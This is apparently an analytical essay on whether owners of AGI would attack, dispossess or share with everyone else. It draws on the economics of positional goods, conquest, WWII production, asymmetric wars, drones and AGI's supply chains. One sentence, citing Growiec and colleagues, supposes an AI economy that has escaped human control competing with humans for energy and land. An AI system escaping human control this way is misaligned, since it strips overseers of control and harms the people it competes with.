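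Drexler recognises that the logarithm alone does not prove the point, and relies on how the choice looks today. Most people on $100,000 a year would care much more about getting a second $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. But someone who already has $100 million may want the second $100 million quite badly, so the parties have to agree on a division in a single decision before the growth arrives.

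MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also think the timing matters. They expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and robot labour to raise them much further, perhaps giving each person thousands of AI and robot assistants. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the future to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but people will become less willing to accept limits as they learn that they stand to gain power from AI.

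AI might also make agreements easier to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could negotiate using both sides' secrets, report only the terms of the deal and forget everything else. That would ease the problem of private information. But a population would need a delegate it could trust, and the elite might be the only supplier.

### Goods that stay scarce

By contrast, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity. Tyssedal studies goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. The economist Fred Hirsch named them positional goods in 1976 because access to them usually depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, such as income or qualifications. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) defines them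 as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all, at least for some years, without a loss of quality. Cars and clothes are scarce too, but technology lets people make more of them.

Some of these limits are physical. AI could paint a million perfect copies of a Vermeer without creating another original. Other limits are social. A status symbol loses its value once everybody has one, and an undiscovered beach loses its charm when crowds arrive, even though the beach itself hasn't changed.

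When people get richer they want more of these goods, but the supply does not grow to match. Hirsch wrote that the good may then become crowded, as suburbs do, its price may rise as in an auction, or people may have to clear more hurdles to get it, such as longer degrees for the same jobs. This can waste effort and leave people no better off. Tyssedal corrects Hirsch's description of competition for these goods as zero-sum, since a city with a nearly fixed supply of housing can still build a few more homes.

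Suppose two families each earn 100 and want the only plot beside a lake. One would pay up to 30 for it and the other up to 25, so the first gets it for slightly more than 25. If their incomes and bids all double, the first family gets the plot for slightly more than 50, and the second still has no plot. Rank doesn't change either, because doubling every income in a town leaves the tenth-richest family in tenth place. Growth that everyone shares equally therefore does little to resolve such disputes. But AGI might raise some incomes more than others. If the first family's income rose to 2,000 and the second's to 200, the first could also buy the plots that the second would have settled for.

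Land is the clearest case of a good that AGI cannot multiply, but it does not have to become unaffordable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* notes that high land prices have led people to use less land, for example by building skyscrapers. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) works out when cheap goods push up the price of scarce assets. In a simple illustration, a household spends 80 on manufactured goods and 20 on rent, and the goods become 90 per cent cheaper. If it buys the same goods as before, it spends 8 on them and can offer up to 92 for a home. If it buys ten times as many goods, it still spends 80 and has nothing extra for rent. Where rents do rise, who gains depends partly on who owns the land, so tenants could have cheap robots but be unable to afford a home.

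Heat also limits how much cheap energy people could use. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that producing half as much fusion power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That much power is thousands of times what people use now, so power stations and grid connections will limit energy use long before heat does. Growiec and colleagues warn that an AI economy that had escaped human control might come into conflict with the human economy over energy, land or minerals if they shared a planet, but not if the AI economy operated in space. An elite could cause a similar conflict if its machines needed the same land and minerals as everyone else.

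Computing power is a less lasting source of scarcity. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* argues that it earns its owners a premium only while working capacity is in short supply. The price of a given amount of computing also keeps falling, so a captured chip would lose value within a few years, whereas a captured mine might not.

Human service may also stay scarce, which would help people who have only their labor to sell. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* cites Starbucks, which tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. If customers keep preferring to be served by people, wages won't fall to zero, but workers might still earn too little to compete with the owners of AI for land.

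Status seems a less likely cause of war. A person who ranks low in wealth can rank high in a choir or a chess club, and robbery rarely earns admiration. Political control is more dangerous because whoever holds it sets the rules for obtaining the rest, including taxes, building permits and mining rights. Drexler concedes that some people's desire for power over others remains a problem, and suggests that strong defences could keep one party's wealth from threatening another. A country can divide political control by law among offices, terms and votes, but it is difficult to make the division last.

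Tyssedal's argument implies that scarcity is very unlikely to end completely, but people generally decide who gets houses, jobs and political offices through auctions, examinations and elections. Whether they would turn to violence instead depends on what they would gain from it.

### Why the strong trade with the weak

The economist Garett Jones points out that very powerful countries already live alongside very weak ones and mostly trade with them. The United States could conquer most of the Caribbean, but it buys the islands' exports and sends them tourists. If strong countries profit more from trade than from plunder today, perhaps an even stronger party would too. Jones was discussing superintelligent AI, but his point applies equally to a human elite that controls it.

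The reply is that the strong trade with the weak because most wealth lies in people, who are hard to seize since they can flee, hide what they know or work badly. The World Bank estimated in 2018 that human capital, the value of people's future earnings, made up 64 per cent of the world's wealth, and natural resources only about 9 per cent. AGI would move most of the value into land, mines, power stations and machines, which will produce for whoever holds them. A conqueror could also replace the defeated people with its own AI, so it would not lose a useful trading partner.

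The earlier example of the bargain between rich and poor illustrates this. Before AGI, wages are 60 and income from property is 40. After AGI, wages are 10 and income from property is 290. Suppose an invader can take 80 per cent of the income from property but only 20 per cent of wages, and that conquest and occupation cost 50. Before AGI, the invader takes 32 from property and 12 from wages, a total of 44, so it loses 6 after costs. After AGI, it takes 232 from property and 2 from wages, a total of 234, so it gains 184.

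The argument applies to any invader. A foreign army would have a reason to attack a country rich in machines, and a revolutionary movement would have a reason to attack the owners of AI. The owners would have much less reason to attack the population, because by then they would already have most of what is worth taking.

### Whether conquest pays

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless conquerors could often profit a good deal from other people's work, contrary to what the reply to Jones assumes. Liberman studied occupied industrial economies, including Western Europe under Nazi Germany and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. Modern economies produce a large surplus, and an occupier that controls the police, the railways and the banks can collect it. Germany took about half of French output in 1943. Most people kept working because they had families to feed and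 feared punishment.

If an invader in the example could use repression to take half of wages instead of 20 per cent, conquest would have made a profit of 12 even before AGI. The peace Jones describes must therefore have other causes besides the difficulty of exploiting workers, and those causes might survive AGI. Liberman's cases also show what an occupier can collect but not whether the war was worth fighting, since Germany's conquests ended in its own ruin.

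In *Producing Security* (2005), Stephen Brooks argues that conquest has become less profitable among the most advanced countries because multinational companies spread production across borders, so an invader captures only part of the supply chain. For example, American companies design many AI chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and those factories rely on Dutch machines with German optics. Whoever seized the factories would soon need spare parts from countries that had just imposed sanctions. Brooks does not claim that this protects poor countries whose wealth is mainly in raw materials.

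The dispersal of chip production across countries makes seizing a factory less attractive, but AGI could weaken this protection. A country whose AI and robots could make every part at home could run a captured factory without foreign suppliers. That would require an enormous industrial base, so the protection should last for some years.

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) makes the best-known statistical case that economic development reduces war. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite it to support their view that rising incomes would make war less likely. But Gartzke argues that development reduces war because modern production relies less on land and minerals and more on knowledge and finance, which are hard to capture. AGI would make knowledge cheap and could make land and minerals relatively more valuable. Incomes would rise, but this reason for peace would disappear. The political scientist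 Allan Dafoe has also criticised the statistics behind Gartzke's further claim that capitalism, not democracy, explains peace between democracies.

Another reason MacAskill and Moorhouse connect wealth with caution is that people spend a larger share of their money on staying alive and avoiding catastrophe as they get richer. This would apply even if land became more valuable, but it would restrain an elite only if its members expected to be in danger themselves.

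Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 shows both the temptation and the risks of seizing property. Most of Kuwait's wealth came from oil, which Iraq did not need Kuwaitis to produce, and Iraqi troops overran the country within about two days. But much of Kuwait's money was invested abroad, where Iraq could not reach it, and that money supported the government in exile. A US-led coalition drove Iraq out after seven months, and the retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

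Defenders could wreck AI infrastructure more easily than an oilfield, by destroying the electrical transformers that supply a data centre, locking its chips remotely or erasing the models. If they disabled nine-tenths of the property in the example, its income would fall from 290 to 29. The invader would take about 25 at a cost of 50, so it would lose money even after AGI. The threat of sabotage works less well for land and minerals because defenders can't erase them.

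A country with nuclear weapons can threaten the conqueror's own wealth. Growth could make this threat worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an industrial base many times larger could build nuclear arsenals many times larger, which would make a nuclear winter much more likely. Richer nuclear states would have stronger reasons to avoid war with one another, but a war between them would kill more people. Weak states without nuclear weapons would still depend on allies and international law, as Kuwait did.

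A powerful country could come to dominate others without fighting them or making them any poorer in absolute terms. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of accelerating growth, the leading economy goes from about 20 times the size of its follower to about 150 times, although both follow the same growth path. They suggest that the first country to develop advanced AI could also claim minerals, parts of the high seas or resources in space before others could reach them. They compare this with Russia, which used better military technology to increase its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, though the comparison is imperfect because Russia took land from people who lived there. Clear rules on who may claim what would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could.

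Seizure within a country can leave the property intact, because a group that takes over the government can transfer shares by decree, as can a revolutionary government or an elected parliament. The argument that AGI makes seizure profitable therefore applies better to a coup or a nationalisation than to a long civil war, in which both sides would destroy the property they were fighting over.

### Four futures inside a country

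In *Four Futures* (2016), the writer Peter Frase assumes that machines can do nearly all work and asks what kind of society would follow. His answer depends on whether people are equal or live in a hierarchy, and on whether goods are abundant or scarce, mainly because of ecological limits.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: people have what they need and do what they like | Rentism: owners charge for things that would cost almost nothing to copy |
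| **Scarcity** | Socialism: people share the limits, with some planning and rationing | Exterminism: the rich keep what there is and no longer need the poor |

Frase calls his four futures a kind of social science fiction and does not assign them probabilities. They are still useful because they separate how much a society can produce from who controls it. Even under communism as Frase describes it, people compete for esteem, which fits Hirsch's idea of positional goods. But people who lost such a contest would still have food and a home.

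Under rentism, goods are scarce only because the law makes them so. Suppose a household machine could print medicine for almost nothing, but a company owned the patent on each design. People would need money for licences but would have little paid work. The owners would depend on courts and police to stop unauthorised copying. This arrangement would give people a motive to break the law, but the most common crime would probably be piracy, which is much safer than rebellion. The owners would also need customers, so they might support a basic income out of self-interest.

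Exterminism is the closest of Frase's futures to a war between an elite and everyone else. He argues that once the rich have no use for the poor, they see them only as a danger and an inconvenience, withdraw behind walls, and may eventually decide to kill them. If the victims could not organise, this would be one-sided violence rather than war.

Frase's two questions are not independent, however. An elite could have all the land and energy it wanted while everyone else in the same country faced scarcity. Total output would then be a poor guide to the danger.

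### Why an elite with plenty would attack, or refuse to share

Greed alone gives such an elite little reason to attack. Suppose the owners already receive 290, and ordinary people's remaining homes and land would bring them another 5. By Drexler's logarithm, the gain is ln(295 / 290), or 0.017. A 1 per cent chance that the attack would go wrong and cost the owners nine-tenths of their income is an expected loss of 0.01 × ln(10), or 0.023, which is larger than the gain. The owners could also buy the land, since nobody else could match their offer.

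The people who control AGI might use the law to remove people who are in their way. From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of families because sheep farming was more profitable than renting to them. Most of the landlords had no wish to harm them. Some tenants resisted, and the authorities sent constables and occasionally soldiers, but there was no war. Many of those evicted moved to the coast or emigrated. If data centres and solar farms became much more valuable than housing, this sort of dispossession would be more likely than extermination.

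Fear would give an elite a stronger motive for violence than greed. People with nothing left to lose might support a movement to confiscate the owners' property, or a few of them might obtain a biological weapon. An elite that believed this could want to strike first. But it would have less drastic ways to protect itself, including surveillance and regular payments, and an attack might provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent. Violence would make sense to the elite mainly if it thought the threat was growing and no payment could remove it. This is again a commitment problem, but here the elite fears the population.

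Rivalry within the elite could also lead to violence, even amid abundance. An owner with a thousand times as much as an ordinary person may still be losing ground to another owner, and only one of them can be the richest or control the government. If owners fought each other, ordinary people would be casualties or recruits, and a side that needed their support might offer them a better deal.

Such an elite's refusal to share is harder to explain, because it would lose so little by sharing. It would even keep its rank, since in Drexler's scenario the billionaires remain billionaires when the poor get spacecraft. Some owners would no doubt be generous. Others might enjoy having people depend on them, or fear that a secure and prosperous population would demand political power next. Under rentism, owners make their income by charging for things they could give away, so generosity would reduce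 that income.

Competition might also put generous owners at a disadvantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a period of very rapid growth could favour the least conscientious countries and companies. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn a return of 50 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and the other gives away a tenth of each year's return, so their fortunes grow by 50 and 45 per cent a year. After twenty years the first owner is about twice as rich as the second and can outbid them for land, chips and political influence. Even an owner who wanted to share might therefore do so only if the law forced rivals to share too, since a tax on both would remove the disadvantage.

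## Wealth as a means: what it takes to fight and win

An AGI owner who became richer than every rival would still have to turn that wealth into armed force, which takes time, factories and other people's cooperation. Some very rich governments have also lost wars to much poorer opponents.

### From money to armies

A government first needs money to fight a war. It can raise taxes, print money, or borrow, including from rich allies. The money is useful only if someone can make the weapons, so the country also needs factories, fuel, and people trained to run and repair machines. It also has to feed everyone who is making shells instead of growing food.

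A long war depends heavily on replacing what the enemy destroys. Suppose two sides each start with 1,000 tanks and lose 150 a month. The first builds 200 a month and the second builds 50. After two months they have 1,100 and 800, so the side with less industry could still win quickly. After ten months the first side has 1,500 tanks and the second has none.

Total income is a poor guide to how much a country can spend on war. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) compares Britain with its colonies before the First World War. Britain had 46 million people with an average income of nearly $5,000 in 1990 prices. The colonies, excluding dominions such as Canada, had 380 million people with an average income of less than $700. Their total incomes were similar, but most of the colonies' income went on keeping people alive. If survival cost $500 a head, Britain had about $207 billion to spare and the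 colonies at most $76 billion.

By the same reasoning, an AI-enabled elite looks formidable. In the earlier example of an economy after AGI, owners receive 290 out of 300 and don't have to feed their machines, while everyone else receives 10 and needs most of it to live. No coalition in either world war had nearly as large an advantage in spare resources.

### The Second World War

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the output of the great powers on each side, in billions of dollars at 1990 prices.

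| Year | Allies | Axis | Allies ÷ Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,629 | 686 | 2.4 |
| 1941 | 1,798 | 911 | 2.0 |
| 1942 | 1,862 | 903 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2,064 | 895 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 2,325 | 748 | 3.1 |

These totals group the powers by their 1942 alliances, so they include the United States and the Soviet Union among the Allies even for years before either was at war. In 1940, after France fell, Britain's own output was little more than half that of Germany, Austria and Italy combined.

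Germany and Japan attacked richer opponents because they expected to win before wealth mattered, and until early 1942 this nearly worked. Harrison attributes their early success to surprise, speed and better soldiers. Once they had failed to win quickly, the Allies had time to mobilise. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies built about 184,000 tanks to the Axis powers' 40,000, and 300,000 combat aircraft to 115,000. Their advantage in soldiers was much smaller, at about 1.4 to 1 over the whole war.

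In 1943 the United States spent 42 per cent of its income on the war, while Germany spent 70 per cent. Applied to the output figures, those shares suggest that the United States still spent well over what Germany, Italy and Japan spent combined. Wealth also made mistakes less damaging. Germany in 1917 and the United States in 1942 both started more arms factories than they could supply with materials. The waste helped to wreck Germany's war economy, but the United States was rich enough to absorb it.

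Poor countries tended to collapse under a large attack. When their factories switched to weapons, farmers had little to buy, so they stopped selling food to the towns. This happened in Russia in the First World War, and China's economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937.

The Soviet Union survived, though it was another country that should have collapsed. By 1942 its output was only about two-thirds of Germany's, yet it built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year, while Germany built 6,200. Harrison explains this by coercion, national feeling, central planning, Allied aid and a system that stopped farmers from withholding food. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Germany was also building submarines and other weapons, but it shows that a government with enough control over its economy can make more weapons than a richer one, at least for a few years. An elite whose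 factories ran on AI might have more of that control than Stalin did, because it would depend less on people who could withhold what they produce.

### How well wealth predicts victory

Political scientists long measured national power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, energy use, iron and steel, soldiers and military spending. This index makes a huge, poor country look strong. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues that power depends on net resources, meaning what remains after a country has fed, policed and protected its people. He approximates this by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, and finds that the result correctly identifies the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP alone or the older index.

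Harrison's figures for China and Japan illustrate the difference. In 1938 China had 3.1 times the population of Japan and its colonies, and about 1.4 times their GDP. By either measure China was stronger. But GDP times GDP per person is the same as GDP squared divided by population, so on Beckley's measure China's strength relative to Japan was

1.4² ÷ 3.1 = 0.63.

Japan comes out about 1.6 times as strong, which fits the early years of their war much better.

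The measure predicts the outcome on the eastern front less well. Germany and the Soviet Union had about the same GDP in 1938, but Soviet income per person was only 40 per cent of Germany's. By Beckley's measure, Germany was therefore 2.5 times as strong, but it lost. Germany was also fighting Britain and the United States, which sent the Soviet Union supplies, so the outcome did not depend only on German and Soviet strength.

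Rich countries are often democracies with well-educated soldiers, so something other than money might explain their victories. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) describes earlier work in which Beckley tried to separate these influences. Among countries with the same GDP per person, democracy and Western culture did not explain differences in military power, and democracy seemed to make countries weaker. Harrison's later study of the two world wars is compatible with this. Prewar income per person accounts for about three-fifths of the variation in how well 20 wartime economies kept up production. But this measures how well countries prepared to fight, and the two wars provide only two observations of who won.

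All of this evidence concerns wars between states, and wealth predicts the winner less consistently in civil wars. In the American Civil War, the Union had about nine-tenths of the country's manufacturing and won. The Spanish Republic began its civil war in 1936 with most of the country's industry and the gold reserves, but it lost, partly because Germany and Italy armed its enemies. A population fighting an AI-enabled elite would badly need a foreign backer to arm it, and might find one in a government that feared the same elite.

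Beckley's reasoning also points to a weakness in an economy run by AGI. GDP per person could be enormous while most people were poor and hostile. The government would then have to spend much more on guarding itself, and multiplying GDP by GDP per person would not capture that cost.

### When the weaker side wins

*How the Weak Win Wars*, by the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft, examines 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. The strong side won 71.5 per cent of them, but its success rate fell from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. Strength here means population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, so the strong sides that lost had more people but were not always richer.

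Arreguin-Toft (2001) attributes the defeats to strategy. A direct strategy is meant to destroy the enemy's army, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla war or the bombing of cities, is meant to break the enemy's will. When both sides used the same kind, the strong side won 76 per cent of the time because nothing offset its advantage, but when they used different kinds, the weak side won 63 per cent of the time. Wars with different kinds of strategy also lasted longer, averaging nearly five years rather than less than three, and a strong country's public and politicians tend to lose patience. The paper counts stalemates as defeats for the strong side, which raises the weak side's win rate.

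The percentages make this finding look more solid than it is. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the number of wars behind the book's nearly identical percentages. The two sides used different strategies in only 22 wars, and the weak side won 14 of them. The weak side also won 35 of the 151 wars in which the strategies matched, so most victories by weak sides came in wars the theory predicts they would lose.

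The theory also doesn't explain much of the decline in strong sides' success rate. Wars with mismatched strategies grew from 6 to 22 per cent of the total. A mismatch lowers the strong side's chance of winning by about 39 percentage points, so this growth should have reduced strong sides' overall success rate by about 6 points, but the rate fell by 39.

Mack's explanation, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), depends less on tactics. He argues that the weaker side wins such wars by exhausting its opponent's political will, even when it is losing on the battlefield. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with about 15,000 soldiers, then lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000. The Vietnamese were fighting for survival, but they could never have invaded France, so for France the war was one concern among many, and more French people opposed it the longer it lasted. In Algeria,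 the French army broke the rebels' network in the capital, but France still gave up the country within a few years.

An AI-enabled elite would be much harder to exhaust in its own country. It couldn't withdraw and carry on as before, because its members might lose their property or their lives if they were defeated. If machines did the fighting, fewer grieving families would also demand peace. Mack's argument applies better to an elite that attacked a distant country, or to owners with enough wealth abroad to leave.

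An army needs skill as well as the will to fight. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that the outcome of modern battles depends mainly on how armies use their forces. Since 1917 firepower has been so deadly that soldiers survive only by spreading out, using cover, and moving while others fire to stop the enemy from shooting back. An army that does this well can hold off one with far more equipment. In July 1944 British forces attacked German positions near Caen with about 1,000 tanks and a huge air bombardment, but gained only a few miles.

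Biddle and Harrison disagree less than they seem to, because Biddle mostly explains battles, while Harrison explains a six-year war in which both sides learned from defeat and the richer one could replace its losses. AGI could shorten the learning. An elite might get expert planning almost at once, and so might its opponents if they had access to similar AI, but either side would need longer to build factories.

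### What cheap drones change

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each. A pilot steers each one through a camera. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated early that year that 60 to 80 per cent of such drones failed to reach their target.

Even so, drones are cheap. Suppose, to be deliberately pessimistic, that only three in ten reach their target and that it takes ten hits to destroy a tank. The attacker then needs about 33 drones costing $20,000 to destroy a vehicle worth several million. A side with a fraction of its enemy's budget can therefore make heavy equipment very expensive to use.

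The advantage can shift back. A Patriot interceptor missile costs around $4 million, about a hundred times as much as the long-range drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine began shooting many of the drones down with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. Whoever can quickly redesign and manufacture a cheap weapon gains the most, which favours a side with capable AI and its own factories.

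Even cheap weapons take a lot of industry to make in large numbers. Most small drones have four motors, so 4.5 million of them need about 18 million motors, along with batteries, cameras and radios. Ukraine makes more of these parts than it used to but still relies heavily on Chinese components. A country that lost access to those suppliers would soon produce fewer drones, even if its engineers were inventive.

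Small groups can often avoid the problem by buying ordinary commercial goods. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which have no aircraft industry, rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. But a few hundred attacks a year require far fewer drones than the millions Ukraine uses to hold a front, and a rebel army on that scale would have to import parts through ports and banks that the elite might control.

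### What AGI itself needs

AGI would run on equipment that somebody has to make, power and repair. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country's power may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has, because enough capable AI agents could replace a skilled workforce. The suppliers of chips, electricity and parts would therefore have some power over the elite. How much power they have would depend on how soon the machines would stop if supplies were cut off.

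| What AGI needs | Who controls it | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Three companies make nearly all the specialised memory. | After years, because installed chips keep working |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators and regulators, but also AI companies with their own generators | Within hours or days, once backup fuel runs out |
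| Data centres | A few large technology companies, under local law | At once on that site, though others may take over the work |
| Robots | Manufacturers mainly in China, Japan and Europe | After months, as spare parts run short |
| Minerals | Mines in many countries, but China refines most rare earths and gallium | After months, as stocks run out |
| Maintenance | Technicians, electricians and outside contractors | After days or months, as equipment fails |

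Cutting off electricity is the quickest way to put pressure on AI companies. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and the largest new sites need about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. AI companies have begun installing gas turbines on their own land because the grid can't supply them fast enough. This also makes them less vulnerable to a power cutoff, although they still depend on someone else's pipeline for the gas.

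Minerals give foreign governments a slower kind of leverage. When China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, some car factories abroad stopped work within weeks, and the restrictions became part of trade talks with the United States. Other countries responded by paying for new mines and refineries, so a supplier that restricts exports also gives its customers a reason to find other sources.

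Workers have less leverage than their importance suggests. A large data centre may need only a few hundred permanent staff. If 300 of them threatened to walk out, the owner could offer each a million dollars to stay, and the $300 million would be a small part of what the site cost. Workers in power stations, ports and chip factories are harder to buy off because there are many more of them, but they would have to act together, and most have no particular quarrel with AI.

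An elite that already ran the government would control the grid, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers and on its own workers.

Amazon said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, more than Britain or Germany spends on defence. But most of that money goes into chips and buildings. American carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft in 1942, but Amazon could not turn its chips and buildings into an army in the same way. The carmakers were also working for the government.

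Data centres are also vulnerable in wartime. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes disrupted its cloud services in the region, and the company advised customers to move their work elsewhere. A company with sites on several continents can survive losing a few buildings, but a local elite that depended on one or two large sites might not.

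*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. But this might also make an attack more tempting, because the attacker would expect less outrage.

### Whether AGI could outgrow its suppliers

These physical limits may hold back construction more than they hold back intelligence. Some people expect the limits to last because they think intelligence cannot get ahead of its physical base. A design for a power station, for example, generates no electricity until somebody has dug the foundations and delivered the turbines. But better software can get more work out of the same chips, so an AI system could become much more capable without any new buildings. It would still need someone else to supply the weapons and robots.

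The opposing view is that AGI would quickly enlarge its own physical base. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI tells human workers step by step how to build and repair things. Later, robots take over the work and build more robots, and each generation of factories helps to build the next. During the first stage, the elite would need a great many manual workers, so people might have more leverage than before, but they would lose it as the robots multiplied.

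The speed of that growth matters more than whether it is possible. Suppose an elite has 50,000 capable robots and needs 5 million to keep its essential industries running without human workers. That is a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. It would take about 20 months if the stock doubled every three months, but nearly seven years if it doubled every year, which would give governments time to react.

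The number of robots is now growing far more slowly than either rate. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that pace the number doubles every eight years, and the elite in the example would wait more than fifty years. Most of these robots are fixed arms that repeat one task. The research firm Omdia estimates that only about 13,000 humanoid robots, which might do more varied work, were shipped worldwide in 2025.

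The Second World War shows roughly what determined people can do without AGI. According to Harrison's figures, American output grew by about 11 per cent a year between 1938 and 1944, partly because idle factories and unemployed people were put back to work. But combat aircraft production tripled in two years, from 24,900 in 1942 to 74,100 in 1944. An economy can therefore switch to making one product much faster than it can grow as a whole. An elite might do the same with robots, if it already had factories to convert.

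Construction times vary just as widely. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in an existing factory building in Memphis in about four months. TSMC began building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached large-scale production only in late 2024. Large electrical transformers can take two years or more to arrive.

A few slow steps can hold up everything else. Suppose a chip factory takes four years to build, and AGI speeds up nine-tenths of the work tenfold but cannot speed up the rest. The factory then takes about nine months. If AGI can speed up only half the work, it takes more than two years. People who stress physical limits and people who expect explosive growth partly disagree about how much of the work AGI cannot speed up, and nobody has measured that share for an economy run by AGI.

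To settle the matter, it would help to know how long a robot has to work to produce as much as it took to make it, including the mining and the electricity, and how many of its parts a factory can make without human labour or imports. It would also help to know whether companies that use the best AI start to finish chip factories and power stations much sooner than before. If robot output doubled every few months while those projects still took years, shortages of chips and power would soon slow the robots' growth.

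Governments could collect most of this evidence. A robot industry needs land, power lines, ore and a lot of traffic, so a company would struggle to hide one, even though it can hide how capable its newest model is.
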